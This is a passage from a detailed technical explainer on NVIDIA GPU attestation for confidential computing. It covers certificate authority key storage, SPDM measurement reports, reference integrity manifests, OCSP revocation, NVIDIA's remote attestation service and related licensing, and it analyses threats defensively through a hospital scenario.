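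A new root is more disruptive. A verifier that holds only an older NVIDIA root will reject a genuine Vera Rubin switch tray until someone installs the new root, and whoever installs it has to be sure it came from NVIDIA. In return, someone who stole an older root's key could not use it to forge a switch-tray chain that ends at the Platform Identity CA.

### Where NVIDIA keeps the CA keys

A GPU's certificate chain is only as trustworthy as the people and machines that can use the CA keys. NVIDIA is most specific about where CA keys are kept for the TPMs in its switch trays. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes three levels of CA above each TPM.

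The top level is a common root, which the "ISS ORCA service" stores and manages. NVIDIA doesn't expand the abbreviation. ORCA might stand for "offline root certificate authority", since root keys are often kept on a machine with no network connection, but this is a guess.

The second-level key belongs to an intermediate CA called the TPM Identity ICA, and NVIDIA stores it in "ISS DLM" at its headquarters. At the third level, issuing CAs at the manufacturing facilities certify individual TPMs. The documentation refers to "multiple instances" for each manufacturing facility, which could mean that each has one CA or several.

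This arrangement lets a factory certify devices without contacting headquarters for each one, and it keeps the more powerful root and TPM Identity keys away from the production line. But each factory then has a key that can create valid device certificates. If a thief copied that key, NVIDIA could revoke that factory's CA and leave the others working. Genuine devices certified by the revoked CA would fail the check too, until NVIDIA gave them new certificates.

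It is tempting to assume that GPUs work the same way, because the chains have a similar shape:

| Level | H100 | Switch-tray TPM | Vera Rubin switch tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Root | NVIDIA Identity Root CA | NVIDIA Platform Identity CA |
| Product | Model | TPM Identity ICA | NVIDIA VR NVL Switch Tray Identity |
| Issuing CA | Provisioner | Provisioning facility ICA | Platform Identity ICA01, 02, 10 and 17 |

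The GPU chain's "provisioner" closely matches the TPM's "provisioning facility", and NVIDIA calls the TPM root "common", so several products may share it. The GPU and TPM chains may therefore have a common design. However, NVIDIA describes key locations only for TPMs, and the GPU's provisioner CA may not be where provisioning happens.

A TPM already has a separate endorsement key, certified by its own manufacturer, when NVIDIA adds its certificate, whereas a GPU gets its first identity when NVIDIA fuses the DIK during manufacturing. NVIDIA has no chip factories, so the fusing probably happens at another company's site, and perhaps not at the sites that assemble switch trays.

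Nertney's earlier statement that NVIDIA keeps each GPU's public key fits two arrangements. A provisioner CA in the factory could sign the certificate immediately, or the factory could send the public key to headquarters for a central CA to sign. Central signing would keep the CA key out of the factory, but it wouldn't remove the need to trust the factory, because a dishonest worker could generate a key pair on a laptop and submit the public half as if it came from a new GPU. NVIDIA could notice this more easily with central signing, because it could compare the number of certificates it had signed with the number of chips the factory had delivered.

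Intel provides a contrast on the CPU side of the same CVM. For *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested Intel processors together with H100s in Google's cloud. According to CENSUS, Intel keeps each processor's root provisioning key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built to hold and use keys without releasing them. CENSUS also found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation keys. Intel could therefore alter a processor's attestation evidence and sign it again, and the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS calls this "malicious and unlikely".

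NVIDIA could not do the same with an existing H100 if it destroys every copy of the DIK outside the GPU. But it could generate a new key pair and certify it as belonging to a GPU that doesn't exist, as could anyone who stole a provisioner key. Checking the signatures would not expose either method. For the hospital, the practical difference is that NVIDIA's method would require an extra certificate, which an auditor with complete issuing records might find, while Intel's would work with a processor that already has a legitimate certificate.

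### Can customers add their own certificates?

A device can hold certificate chains from issuers other than its maker. SPDM provides up to eight numbered slots for certificate chains. In NVIDIA's network cards, slot 0 contains NVIDIA's chain. The ConnectX-9 lets customers put their own chains in other slots, so a cloud company could certify each card when it arrived at the data centre. Software that checks the company's chain could then distinguish its cards from genuine NVIDIA cards that someone else had bought.

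If a customer certifies a derived key and the inputs to that key change, the certificate no longer matches the key. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes specifications for data-centre hardware, calls this "certificate deactivation". On a GPU, a firmware update could deactivate a certificate for the AK but not one for the DIK.

By contrast, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), all of the company's external root-of-trust chips have certificates that chain to an NVIDIA root, and it doesn't support attestation certificates from any other issuer.

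Neither rule settles the question for GPUs. The ConnectX-9 rule covers a network card. The rule for external chips may apply to the Microchip controller on an H100 board, but that controller is separate from the GPU, which has its own key and chain. The driver code gives a partial answer. It opens the encrypted session with the default certificate slot, so even if a GPU accepted a customer's chain in another slot, the driver would not use that chain to set up the session. The verifier that Gu and colleagues traced would not accept the customer's chain in place of NVIDIA's either, because it ends every GPU chain with its own copy of NVIDIA's root.

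A customer's certificate chain would help the hospital only in combination with NVIDIA's. The customer is the GPU's operator, which the hospital doesn't trust, and the operator could put its own certificate on a fake GPU. If the hospital required both chains for the same device identity key (DIK), a thief with a stolen NVIDIA provisioner key would also need the operator's signature. That would protect the patient notes from an outside thief, but not from an operator who had the stolen key.

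## What the GPU reports and how it is checked against NVIDIA's manifests

A valid certificate chain shows that an attestation key (AK) belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU, but it doesn't show which firmware the GPU has loaded or which mode it is in. The hospital gets that information from the attestation report, which the GPU signs with the AK. The hospital also needs NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests (RIMs), because it can't tell from a hash alone whether the firmware is correct.

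The hospital can run the check inside its own CVM. The current tool is nvattest, a command-line program that collects the evidence and returns the result with a single command. It is part of an open-source kit that NVIDIA wrote to replace the Python tools in nvTrust. Gu and colleagues traced the check through nvTrust, and NVIDIA publishes one list of results that covers both the old and new tools.

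NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a local check in which the customer's machine compares the values but normally fetches manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA's servers. A site without an internet connection can give the verifier a previously downloaded manifest file, but Nertney warns that the site's revocation information may be out of date.

### From the nonce to a signed report

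The verifier starts each check by generating a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and rejects any report that contains a different one. This prevents the operator from saving a good report, loading flawed firmware and then sending the saved report again. NVIDIA's software requires a 32-byte nonce, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so an old report has almost no chance of containing the right one.

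If a program in the CVM picks the nonce and checks the report, the hospital receives only a verdict and has to trust that program. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* gives separate instructions for these steps. The user generates a nonce, one command saves the GPU's evidence to a file, and another verifies it. The hospital could send its own nonce to the CVM, get the evidence back and verify it on a computer in its own building.

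In the sequence that Gu and colleagues traced, the verifier checks the certificate chain before it requests the report. It rejects any chain that doesn't have exactly five certificates, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. It then replaces the driver's root certificate, which a compromised driver could have forged, with its own copy from verifier_device_root.pem.

With this substitution, the hospital trusts the file instead of the driver. An attacker who could edit the file inside the CVM could install a false root, so the CPU's evidence about the CVM needs to cover the verifier and its files as well as the driver. After the substitution, the verifier checks each signature in the chain and queries NVIDIA's OCSP service for the certificates' revocation status.

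The verifier then passes the nonce to the driver, which sends the GPU an SPDM request for measurements. The GPU's reply follows SPDM 1.1. The table shows the main parts of the exchange.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | The verifier's nonce |
| Measurement records | 64 numbered records, each with a measurement specification, a size and a hash |
| Opaque data | The versions of the driver and the VBIOS, and other identifying details |
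| Signature | The GPU's signature, made with the AK |

SPDM calls the third part "opaque" because the standard leaves its format to the manufacturer. The hashes are 48-byte SHA-384 values, so 64 of them take up 3,072 bytes.

Google Cloud stores the request and the response together as the raw report. A verifier needs both, because an SPDM signature covers both:

signature = Sign(private AK, H(request ‖ response))

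The signature covers a hash of the request and the response, excluding the signature itself. If the operator reuses Monday's report but pastes Tuesday's nonce into the request, the hash changes and Monday's signature no longer matches it.

The verifier also compares the firmware identifier (FWID) in the certificate with the one in the report. In DICE key derivation, this identifier is a hash of the firmware to which a key belongs. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the list of results that the verifier returns, includes this comparison, and the check has succeeded on an H100. H100 certificates therefore contain a firmware identifier, a point that Gu and colleagues' description of the certificate chain left unclear.

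It is less clear that the comparison would catch the thief from the "hello" example, who steals an AK from flawed firmware and signs a report listing the fixed version's measurements. Because the thief writes the whole report, they could copy the FWID from the old certificate into it, and the two identifiers would match. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check the FWID against the firmware version named in the report, for instance by finding the same hash in the manifest. NVIDIA's list of results doesn't include such a check.

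### Finding the right manifests

The opaque data give the verifier the two version numbers it needs. It compares them with the versions that the driver reports separately, and then requests one manifest for the driver and one for the VBIOS. These are the identifiers of two real manifests:

NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05

NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001

GH100 is the chip in an H100, and 535.104.05 is a driver version. In the second identifier, the first three numbers are the board number, the product variant and the board ID, according to NVIDIA's naming convention. The convention doesn't cover the last part, which appears to be the VBIOS version, 96.00.5E.00.01, without its dots. Different boards with the same chip can therefore share a driver manifest but need different VBIOS manifests.

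NVIDIA's *RIM Introduction* describes the RIM service as a central, cloud-based store for these files. Users can query it for a list of every available identifier or for a single manifest. NVIDIA's *Get RIM by ID* documents the second query, which returns the manifest as encoded text, along with its format, the date of its last update and a SHA-256 hash.

The published examples differ on whether a user needs an account. The IETF wiki's queries from April 2025 worked without one, while each query in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* includes a key from an NVIDIA developer account. NVIDIA's terms require a company to buy an enterprise licence before it builds the service into a paid product.

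The SHA-256 hash in the reply can reveal a damaged download, but a forger who replaced the manifest could replace the hash too. NVIDIA's signature on the manifest protects against forgery. The signature would still be valid if the operator substituted a genuine manifest from another version, so the verifier also checks that the manifest's version matches the GPU's.

This method of choosing a manifest has a weakness. Suppose a fixed VBIOS has been available for a year, but the operator installs an old one with a known flaw, and the GPU's fuses don't block it. The GPU correctly reports the old version, the verifier downloads the manifest for that version, and every measurement matches, so the GPU passes.

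NVIDIA can prevent this by revoking the certificate behind the old manifest. The troubleshooting guide tells users who see a revoked status to change to another driver or VBIOS. The hospital can also set its own minimum versions, since the verifier returns both version numbers with its result. Nertney treats this as part of the check, which should confirm that the user expects and trusts the versions on the GPU. The minimum matters more for the VBIOS because the operator can rewrite it, whereas the hospital chooses the driver when it builds its CVM.

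### The two manifest formats

NVIDIA writes its driver and VBIOS manifests for Hopper and Blackwell as Software Identification (SWID) tags, which are XML files. The Trusted Computing Group adapted these tags for manifests. According to NSA's *TCG Component RIM*, the group's standard for components covers hardware such as graphics adapters and supports SPDM.

NVIDIA's guide prints a shortened sample for driver 590.16 on the GB100, a Blackwell chip. Its main fields are:

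| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| name | GB100 | The GPU model |
| colloquialVersion | 590.16 | The driver version |
| index | 0 | The record in the report to compare |
| active | False | Whether the manifest sets a value for this record |
| alternatives | 1 | How many hashes are acceptable |
| Hash0 | A row of zeros | The first acceptable hash |
| size | 48 | The length of the hash in bytes |

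The guide doesn't define "active" or "alternatives", so their meanings here come from the names and from the way the verifier uses the manifests.

For its network devices, NVIDIA uses the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which the IETF is developing. CoRIM files are binary and therefore compact. The RIM service's entire reply for one version of the ConnectX-7 firmware was 1,164 bytes and contained five measurements (a version number and four SHA-512 hashes). The ConnectX-7 was the only product with a CoRIM file when the IETF contributors examined the service in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* now also lists the ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3.

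The IETF contributors criticised how NVIDIA used the CoRIM format. CoRIM's designers wanted each set of reference values to identify the product it describes, so that a verifier could handle manifests from many manufacturers in the same way. NVIDIA put only the vendor's name next to the values and identified the product only in the identifiers for the whole file, so a general-purpose verifier would need extra code to work out which card the values belonged to.

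### A comparison with one failure

Before comparing anything, the verifier combines the acceptable hashes from the driver and VBIOS manifests into one list. It reports an error if both manifests have an active value at the same index, because it would be unclear which one to use. It then goes through the report record by record.

The following example has four records instead of 64 and shortens each hash to four characters.

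| Index | Manifest with an active value | Acceptable hashes | Hash in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | VBIOS | a1f0 | a1f0 | Match |
| 1 | Driver | 77c2 or 09be | 09be | Match |
| 2 | Neither | None | 5d10 | Not compared |
| 3 | Driver | e834 | 1b6f | Mismatch |

The GPU fails because the two hashes at index 3 differ. A verifier can't tell from them how large the change is, so it can't treat a GPU with 63 correct records as nearly safe.

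A user who rents H100s on Google's cloud reported a failure of this kind there in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026). The certificates, nonce, versions and all the signatures passed, but at index 9 the manifest's hash began 4b3ed0f8 and the GPU's began c80a9b62.

The same two values appeared on 19 February and 2 March 2026, both times after the virtual machine rebooted. The GPU had passed on 1 March after a fresh start. Rebooting again didn't help, but stopping the machine completely and starting it again did. lripoll96 pointed out that random corruption would be unlikely to produce the same wrong hash twice. Google Cloud now lists the mismatch as a known issue and is working on a fix with NVIDIA.

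NVIDIA's sample manifest doesn't show what index 9 measures, because its entries have generic names such as "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1". NVIDIA also publishes a list of the general categories measured, but the list doesn't match them to index numbers. The categories are: fixed hardware settings, firmware and VBIOS, the state of the hardware during startup, changing states during operation, low-level code that the driver loads, and signed proprietary data. For its network cards, NVIDIA does publish a table that describes the individual measurements.

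Without such a table for GPUs, a customer can't judge how serious a mismatch is. The hospital's safest response is to withhold the patient notes until the GPU passes, even if the cause turns out to be a harmless bug. NVIDIA similarly advises that if a GPU in production mode with supported software still fails, the user should stop using the system and find one that passes.

### Switching the GPU to ready

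After a successful check, someone with control of the CVM, or a program acting for them, still has to set the GPU to its ready state with a separate command. Until then, in the full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work. The setting doesn't survive a reboot, so Google Cloud tells its customers to repeat the command after each one.

This step helps prevent accidents, but it is weak evidence that anyone has checked the GPU. An administrator inside the CVM can give the command without running the verifier, or after the verifier returns a failure. CENSUS found that the attestation report doesn't show the ready state, so the hospital can't use the report to confirm that state remotely.

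In devtools mode, the setting is on from the start. NVIDIA lists this as a known issue and tells users to attest the GPU before giving it any work, because a GPU in devtools mode will fail attestation. A hospital that skipped attestation and relied on the driver to refuse work could send notes to a GPU with its performance counters exposed. It would be safer for one program to run the verifier and give the ready command only if the GPU passes, and for the CPU's evidence to cover that program.

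### Who decides which measurements are correct

The manifests have their own certificate chain, with a separate root from the one for GPU identities. A GPU's manifest file includes the certificates needed to check its signature, except that the verifier again supplies its own copy of the root. The certificate at the other end of the chain contains the public key for checking the file's signature.

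The network cards use a similar hierarchy. NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* describes a root, an intermediate CA for each product, and a signer for that product's manifests. The cards' CoRIM files contain a web link to the signer's certificate and a hash of it, whereas the GPU files contain the certificates themselves. The IETF contributors thought including the whole chain would be more practical for CoRIM too.

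Separate chains limit the damage from a stolen key. Someone who steals a manifest-signing key can't use it to certify a fake GPU. They also can't use it to run malicious firmware on a real GPU, because secure boot requires a signature from a different NVIDIA key. They could sign a manifest that accepts a genuine GPU in devtools mode, or one that accepts a flawed VBIOS after NVIDIA has withdrawn the original manifest, but they would still have to get the hospital's verifier to use the forged file.

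A thief with a key that certifies GPUs could download NVIDIA's manifests and copy the expected hashes into a fake GPU's report. The report would then match the manifests at every index, without the thief having to forge one. The manifests help detect a genuine GPU running the wrong firmware, but they add almost no protection against a fake GPU with a valid certificate.

NVIDIA also writes the firmware that the manifests describe. According to NVIDIA, its build process generates the manifests together with the driver and VBIOS. If an attacker adds malicious code to NVIDIA's source files before a build and nobody notices, NVIDIA signs the resulting firmware and publishes a manifest with its hashes. A GPU running that firmware passes every check, because the firmware is what NVIDIA released.

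NVIDIA presents storing the manifests outside the customer's infrastructure as a security advantage. This stops a dishonest operator from editing the list of correct values, but it doesn't protect against a mistake or a break-in at NVIDIA. The hospital would need a second source of reference values for that.

For the CPU, customers can produce some of those values themselves. CENSUS prepared an Ubuntu system image, calculated in advance what one of Intel's measurement registers should contain, and found that the register on the running machine matched exactly. It couldn't check everything this way, because Google doesn't publish the source code of the firmware that starts the CVM. For the GPU, outsiders lack both the firmware's source code and a description of what each record covers.

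A researcher could hash the GSP's firmware, which is an ordinary file in the CVM, and look for the result in the driver manifest. A match would link one manifest record to that file, but the absence of a match would prove little, because the GPU may measure only part of the file or combine it with other data.

### When repaired GPUs failed attestation

Some GPUs that NVIDIA considered sound have also failed the check against its manifests. They were Hopper cards that had undergone the memory repair described earlier, in which a blown fuse switches off a faulty channel of HBM3 memory. NVIDIA introduced the repair to avoid unnecessary returns.

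Older drivers in the 550 series didn't recognise the hardware configuration of repaired cards as valid, so these cards could fail with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA's advisory lists five affected versions: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. Version 550.127.05 fixed the problem.

A new driver can correct the hardware mismatch, even though the blown fuse stays blown, because changing the driver also changes the firmware it loads onto the GPU and the manifest that the verifier downloads. NVIDIA may have added the repaired configuration to the acceptable hashes or changed what the firmware measures. The advisory doesn't specify which.

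NVIDIA suggests that customers who see the failure before upgrading show the advisory to their security teams, to confirm that the repair is the cause. But the advisory can't confirm this for a particular card, because it doesn't list the affected index numbers or the hashes a repaired card should produce. An operator who had tampered with a GPU could also point to it. Upgrading is a better test. If the card still fails with 550.127.05, the hospital should look for another explanation.

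The advisory also states that failures caused by the repair are not a security vulnerability. That is reasonable, because the verifier rejected a good card and exposed no data. Repeated false alarms can still weaken security if they lead administrators to ignore failures or set the GPU to ready anyway.

### Several GPUs and their switches

Large models often need more than one GPU. In NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, one CVM controls eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, chips that pass data between the GPUs over NVLink connections. This mode doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, so a compromised switch could read whatever passes through it. The hospital therefore needs evidence from all 12 devices.

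The switches have their own manifests, with identifiers such as NV_SWITCH_BIOS_5612_0002_890_96105E0001. Twelve good reports would not rule out that the operator had connected the GPUs through some other switch. The results for a GPU can include identifiers for its connections to the switches, so a verifier could compare them with the switches it has checked and detect one that doesn't belong.

The evidence differs between configurations, so Google Cloud defines separate formats for a single GPU, Protected PCIe and its multi-GPU passthrough mode. Blackwell systems that encrypt the links between GPUs give a compromised switch less opportunity to read the data.

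### What a pass leaves open

NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the NVIDIA driver running in the CVM, although the term "driver manifest" suggests that it does. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum changed the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system, and found that the GPU still passed. According to an explanation in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, along with the VBIOS and fuses.

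A GPU can therefore pass attestation while a malicious driver leaks the patient notes. CENSUS reached the same conclusion in its tests and recommends checking the driver through the CPU's attestation, with tools that measure files or protect the whole system disk from changes. Google Cloud advises customers to turn on Secure Boot in the CVM so that it accepts only drivers signed by the operating system's distributor.

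The GPU's report also doesn't identify which model, process or container (a program packaged with the files it needs) used the GPU. The measurements cover the GPU's hardware, firmware and settings, and NVIDIA's published categories don't include customers' programs. If the hospital sets up its own CVM, it can choose the model itself. If it instead buys access from an AI company that runs the CVM, the company could substitute a cheaper model for the one it advertised, and the GPU's report could look the same.

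To detect the substitution, the hospital would need measurements from the CVM that cover the AI software and the model's weights. The company could publish the expected values, or an outside auditor could confirm them. The GPU's report would still be useful. If it came from the GPU in that machine, it would show that the measured software had a properly configured GPU available.

A report describes the GPU's state when it answers the request, so a pass doesn't guarantee its state later. NVIDIA recommends attesting regularly. Repeating the check can reveal changes in what the GPU measures, but it can't detect an attack that leaves all the measured values unchanged.

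Firmware that matches the manifest can still have flaws. An attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved VBIOS without changing the file, and the GPU will keep passing the check until NVIDIA revokes the manifest's certificate or the hospital raises its minimum version.

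## Revocation checks and NVIDIA's remote attestation service

If a GPU's key leaks or someone finds a flaw in an approved VBIOS, NVIDIA can revoke the corresponding certificate, and verifiers learn of the revocation from NVIDIA's OCSP service. According to its *Releases* page, the service launched on 29 July 2023 and at launch covered H100 device identity certificates and the certificates for H100 driver and VBIOS manifests.

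Most certificates expire, which limits how long a mistake can last, but the certificate chains in Intel's (2026) sample result for Blackwell GPUs expire on 31 December 9999, the date X.509 uses for certificates with no set end. If real chains have the same date, revocation is the only way to retire a GPU's identity. The manifest certificates in the sample expire in October and December 2027. NVIDIA tells users to install a newer version when that happens, so a driver can stop passing attestation simply because it is old.

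### Asking about a certificate

The verifier doesn't send NVIDIA the whole certificate. It sends a hash of the issuer's name, a hash of the issuer's public key and the certificate's serial number, and it can add a nonce. NVIDIA lists three possible answers, which have these meanings in the OCSP standard:

| Answer | Meaning | What a careful verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The issuer has not revoked a certificate with this serial number | Continues |
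| Revoked | The issuer has withdrawn the certificate, permanently or for now | Rejects it |
| Unknown | The service has no information about the certificate | Rejects it |

A "good" answer doesn't prove that NVIDIA issued the certificate. The standard lets a service answer "good" for a serial number that the issuer has never used, though a stricter service can answer "unknown" instead. NVIDIA doesn't specify which its service does. Even with a stricter service, a thief with a stolen provisioner key could give a fake GPU's certificate the same serial number as a genuine GPU's. The verifier would then send the same query for both, and NVIDIA would answer "good" for both.

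NVIDIA's documentation includes a real OCSP response, which the service produced at 05:56:09 GMT on 11 September 2024. Its status is "good", and its next update is listed as exactly 24 hours later. A key named "NVIDIA OCSP Responder L3 GH100 002" signed it. The key's certificate was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, and has a marker that tells software not to check whether that certificate has been revoked. Without the marker, the verifier could get stuck in a loop, querying the responder about the responder's own certificate. But the marker also means that anyone who stole the key could have signed "good" responses until the certificate expired, unless NVIDIA revoked the CA above it.

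NVIDIA's example command for the service turns off both the nonce and the check on the response's signature. This is fine for inspecting a response by hand, but in a script that decides whether to trust a GPU, it would let the operator forge the response.

### The second nonce

The verifier has already used one nonce to make sure the GPU's report is new, and it can send another to the OCSP service to make sure the service's answer is new. Suppose the operator extracts the DIK from a GPU and saves a "good" answer about its certificate at 9:00 on Monday. NVIDIA learns of the theft and revokes the certificate at 10:00. Without a nonce, the operator can intercept the hospital's queries and return the saved answer until 9:00 on Tuesday. A nonce prevents this because the saved answer doesn't contain the number the verifier has just generated.

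nvTrust sends this nonce by default. In February 2025, NVIDIA's *Release/v2.3.0* added an option to leave it out of local GPU checks, along with settings for the addresses of the OCSP and manifest services. These changes probably belong together. A customer who wants to keep saved answers on a nearby server has to point the verifier at that server, and a saved answer can't include a fresh nonce.

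### Certificates on hold

In X.509, an issuer can reverse a revocation only if its reason code is certificate hold. NVIDIA uses this code to mark manifests for pre-release drivers, so "on hold" here usually means that NVIDIA hasn't released the driver yet.

Until 5 December 2024, NRAS passed GPUs with drivers whose certificates were on hold, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* page for NRAS. Since then, such a GPU has failed unless the customer adds a request header that permits certificates on hold. The Python tools have a matching setting, which is off by default, and the result includes a warning when a certificate is on hold. Customers can check the status of a version's manifest in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* before installing that version.

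The permission applies to any driver on hold. If a hospital turned the setting on to test something else, and NVIDIA later put a released driver on hold while it investigated a flaw, the hospital would keep accepting that driver, with only the warning to alert it.

When NVIDIA permanently revokes a manifest's certificate, the driver or VBIOS still runs, but a GPU using it no longer passes attestation. To revoke one driver version without affecting others, NVIDIA needs a separate signing certificate for each version. It seems to have these, since it can put individual pre-release drivers on hold. If the revoked certificate is instead in the GPU's own chain, NVIDIA advises the customer to stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

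### What NRAS does with the evidence

A customer who doesn't want to run a verifier can send the GPU's evidence to NRAS. According to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*, the request contains a 32-byte nonce, the GPU's architecture, and a list of each GPU's evidence and certificates. The evidence is the SPDM request and response, encoded as text.

NRAS then runs the same checks as a local verifier, including the queries to the OCSP and manifest services. If it can't finish, it returns an error code and an empty result. It uses separate codes for a failure to reach the OCSP service, a revoked certificate and an unknown certificate.

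NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS describes the service as running in a "secure, attested enclave in the cloud". One of the error codes refers to a missing "Nitro" attestation document, which suggests the service uses Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines. The result fields NVIDIA lists don't include evidence about this enclave, so a customer reading the result has to trust NVIDIA's description of it.

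The result is an Entity Attestation Token, a format defined in RFC 9711. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the format describes a bundle of JSON Web Tokens, which are pieces of structured text with a signature attached. One token gives the overall result, and there is another for each GPU or switch. The hospital, as the relying party, can check the bundle in four steps:

1. It downloads NRAS's public key from an address that NVIDIA publishes and checks the signature on the overall token.
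2. It checks that the token contains the nonce it chose for this request.
3. It hashes each device's token and compares the hash with the one listed in the overall token, so that nobody can swap in a result for another GPU.
4. It reads the results and applies its own rules, such as a minimum VBIOS version.

A relying party checks the token's signature instead of the GPU's evidence, so someone who stole the signing key could sign a token reporting that a nonexistent GPU passed attestation, without forging a certificate chain or a measurement.

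Software other than the hospital's may also need to read the token. For example, a model company might want its cloud provider to release a decryption key automatically when a GPU passes attestation. According to a GitHub request to NVIDIA, *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, NRAS publishes its key but lacks a small standard file that Amazon's login system needs to accept tokens from an outside issuer. Customers have to write a go-between program instead, which they must also secure.

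### A sample token

The table shows the main fields for one of the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample. Such fields are known as claims.

| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | true | Every GPU in the request passed |
| iss | NRAS's address | Who issued the token |
| eat_nonce | Begins dfd20f0d | The nonce for this request |
| hwmodel | GB100 | The chip |
| ueid | A 48-digit number | The identity of this particular GPU |
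| secboot | true | Secure boot is on |
| dbgstat | disabled | Debugging is off |
| measres | success | The measurements match the manifests |
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | 590.48.01 | The driver version |
| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The VBIOS version |
| x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status | good | The OCSP answer for the certificate chain |
| x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches | true | The OCSP answer was new |
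| x-nvidia-attestation-warning | null | No certificate is on hold |

The two OCSP claims appear three times for each GPU, once each for the certificate chains of the GPU, the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest. Older tokens combined the two into a single claim that a chain was valid. Because the claims are now separate, the hospital can write a rule that rejects an OCSP response without a matching nonce.

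The token from NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) contains NVIDIA's verdict on the measurements but not the measurements, so the recipient can't repeat the comparison. The first version of NVIDIA's claims had fields for the index and value of each mismatch, but the current version doesn't. If a GPU fails attestation through NRAS, the user may therefore have to run a local verifier to find out which measurement didn't match.

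### Three ways to divide the work

NVIDIA's nvTrust documentation describes three attestation arrangements. They differ in where the GPU's measurements are compared with reference values, but in all three NVIDIA signs both the reference values and the revocation responses.

| Arrangement | Where the comparison happens | Manifests | Revocation status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA-managed (NRAS) | NVIDIA's cloud | NRAS fetches them | NRAS queries it | A token from NVIDIA for each check |
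| Hybrid (local verifier) | The customer's machine | From NVIDIA, or from a saved file | From NVIDIA, or from a short-lived cache | Produced locally |
| Customer-managed (Trust Outpost) | The customer's site | From NVIDIA, through a local cache | From NVIDIA, through a local cache | Produced on site |

NVIDIA rates the first arrangement highest for security in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, but doesn't explain why. NRAS has one advantage over a verifier inside the CVM, because malware in the CVM can't change a verdict that NVIDIA signs elsewhere. But the hospital can get the same advantage by checking the evidence on its own computer, without having to trust NRAS's signing key. It can also read the checking program's source code.

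NVIDIA's *Integration Options* is inconsistent about the other two arrangements. It says the local verifier has "zero network dependencies after setup" but rates its network dependency "medium" in the same table. The "medium" rating is more accurate for an ordinary installation, since NVIDIA lists the manifest and OCSP services among its components. An earlier version rated Trust Outpost's network dependency "none", which NVIDIA has since changed to "low".

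### Intel Trust Authority

Intel's attestation service also relies on NVIDIA to check GPUs. If the hospital's CVM runs on an Intel processor, Intel's client program collects evidence about the CVM and up to eight GPUs and sends it to Intel Trust Authority. Intel checks the CPU evidence itself but forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. Intel then verifies the token that NRAS returns, copies its claims into a larger token with the CPU's claims, and signs it. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, also describe a second route in which the client calls NRAS directly.

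The hospital gets one token to check instead of two, but it relies on Intel to copy NVIDIA's verdict correctly, because the copied section in Intel's sample doesn't include NVIDIA's signature. If NRAS is down, Intel issues no token, even when the CPU's evidence is valid. A slow reply can also cause a failure, because the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel recommends that customers have their software retry.

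Intel also offers the option of checking GPU evidence with its own verifier. This avoids a call to NRAS during each check, but the verifier still gets its manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. Intel has no independent knowledge of what an NVIDIA GPU's firmware measurements should be or which GPUs' certificates NVIDIA has revoked. Intel's verifier doesn't yet handle errors the same way NRAS does, so a customer who switches should test what happens when NVIDIA's services don't respond.

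Cloud companies can also run verifiers. Alibaba Cloud, for example, includes its own verdict on a GPU in its tokens. This is useful to a customer checking a machine in another company's data centre, but a customer using Alibaba's machines would be relying on the operator to verify its own hardware.

### API keys and licences

Anyone could use the three services without an account until 2025, when NVIDIA announced that they would require an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer, from 15 August. In the same notice, NVIDIA described a milder rule, under which it would slow down requests without a valid key.

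The milder rule seems to have taken effect. NRAS began checking authorisation in January 2025 but processed every request regardless of the result. On 5 August, ten days before the deadline, NVIDIA changed how software must send the key, which broke older versions of nvTrust for customers who used a key. In June 2026, Intel still described the NRAS key as optional but strongly recommended one for production use. Intel warned that without a key, NVIDIA may limit requests and doesn't guarantee that the service will be available.

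One key covers NRAS, OCSP and the manifest service, according to NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation*. NVIDIA's terms restrict the free tier to internal testing, development and research, and prohibit production use. Customers also need NVIDIA's written approval to use its output to develop competing products. To use these services when processing patient notes, the hospital would need a paid licence, either its own or its provider's.

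NVIDIA also collects data from these checks, including the customer's IP address and the certificates that identify the GPU. The terms for the free tier also list the "device unique identity key pair", which would include the private key. This wording is almost certainly careless, because the evidence contains only the public key, and a GPU that disclosed its private key could no longer prove its identity.

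### Working without an internet connection

Some confidential work runs on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. The local verifier's OCSP query will time out there, even with a saved manifest.

NVIDIA's current software kit has some of the parts needed. NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* documentation lists a store for manifests on disk, and NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a cache for revocation answers. The customer chooses how long the cache keeps each answer, but it never keeps one past the next-update time set by NVIDIA:

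time kept = min(customer's limit, time until next update)

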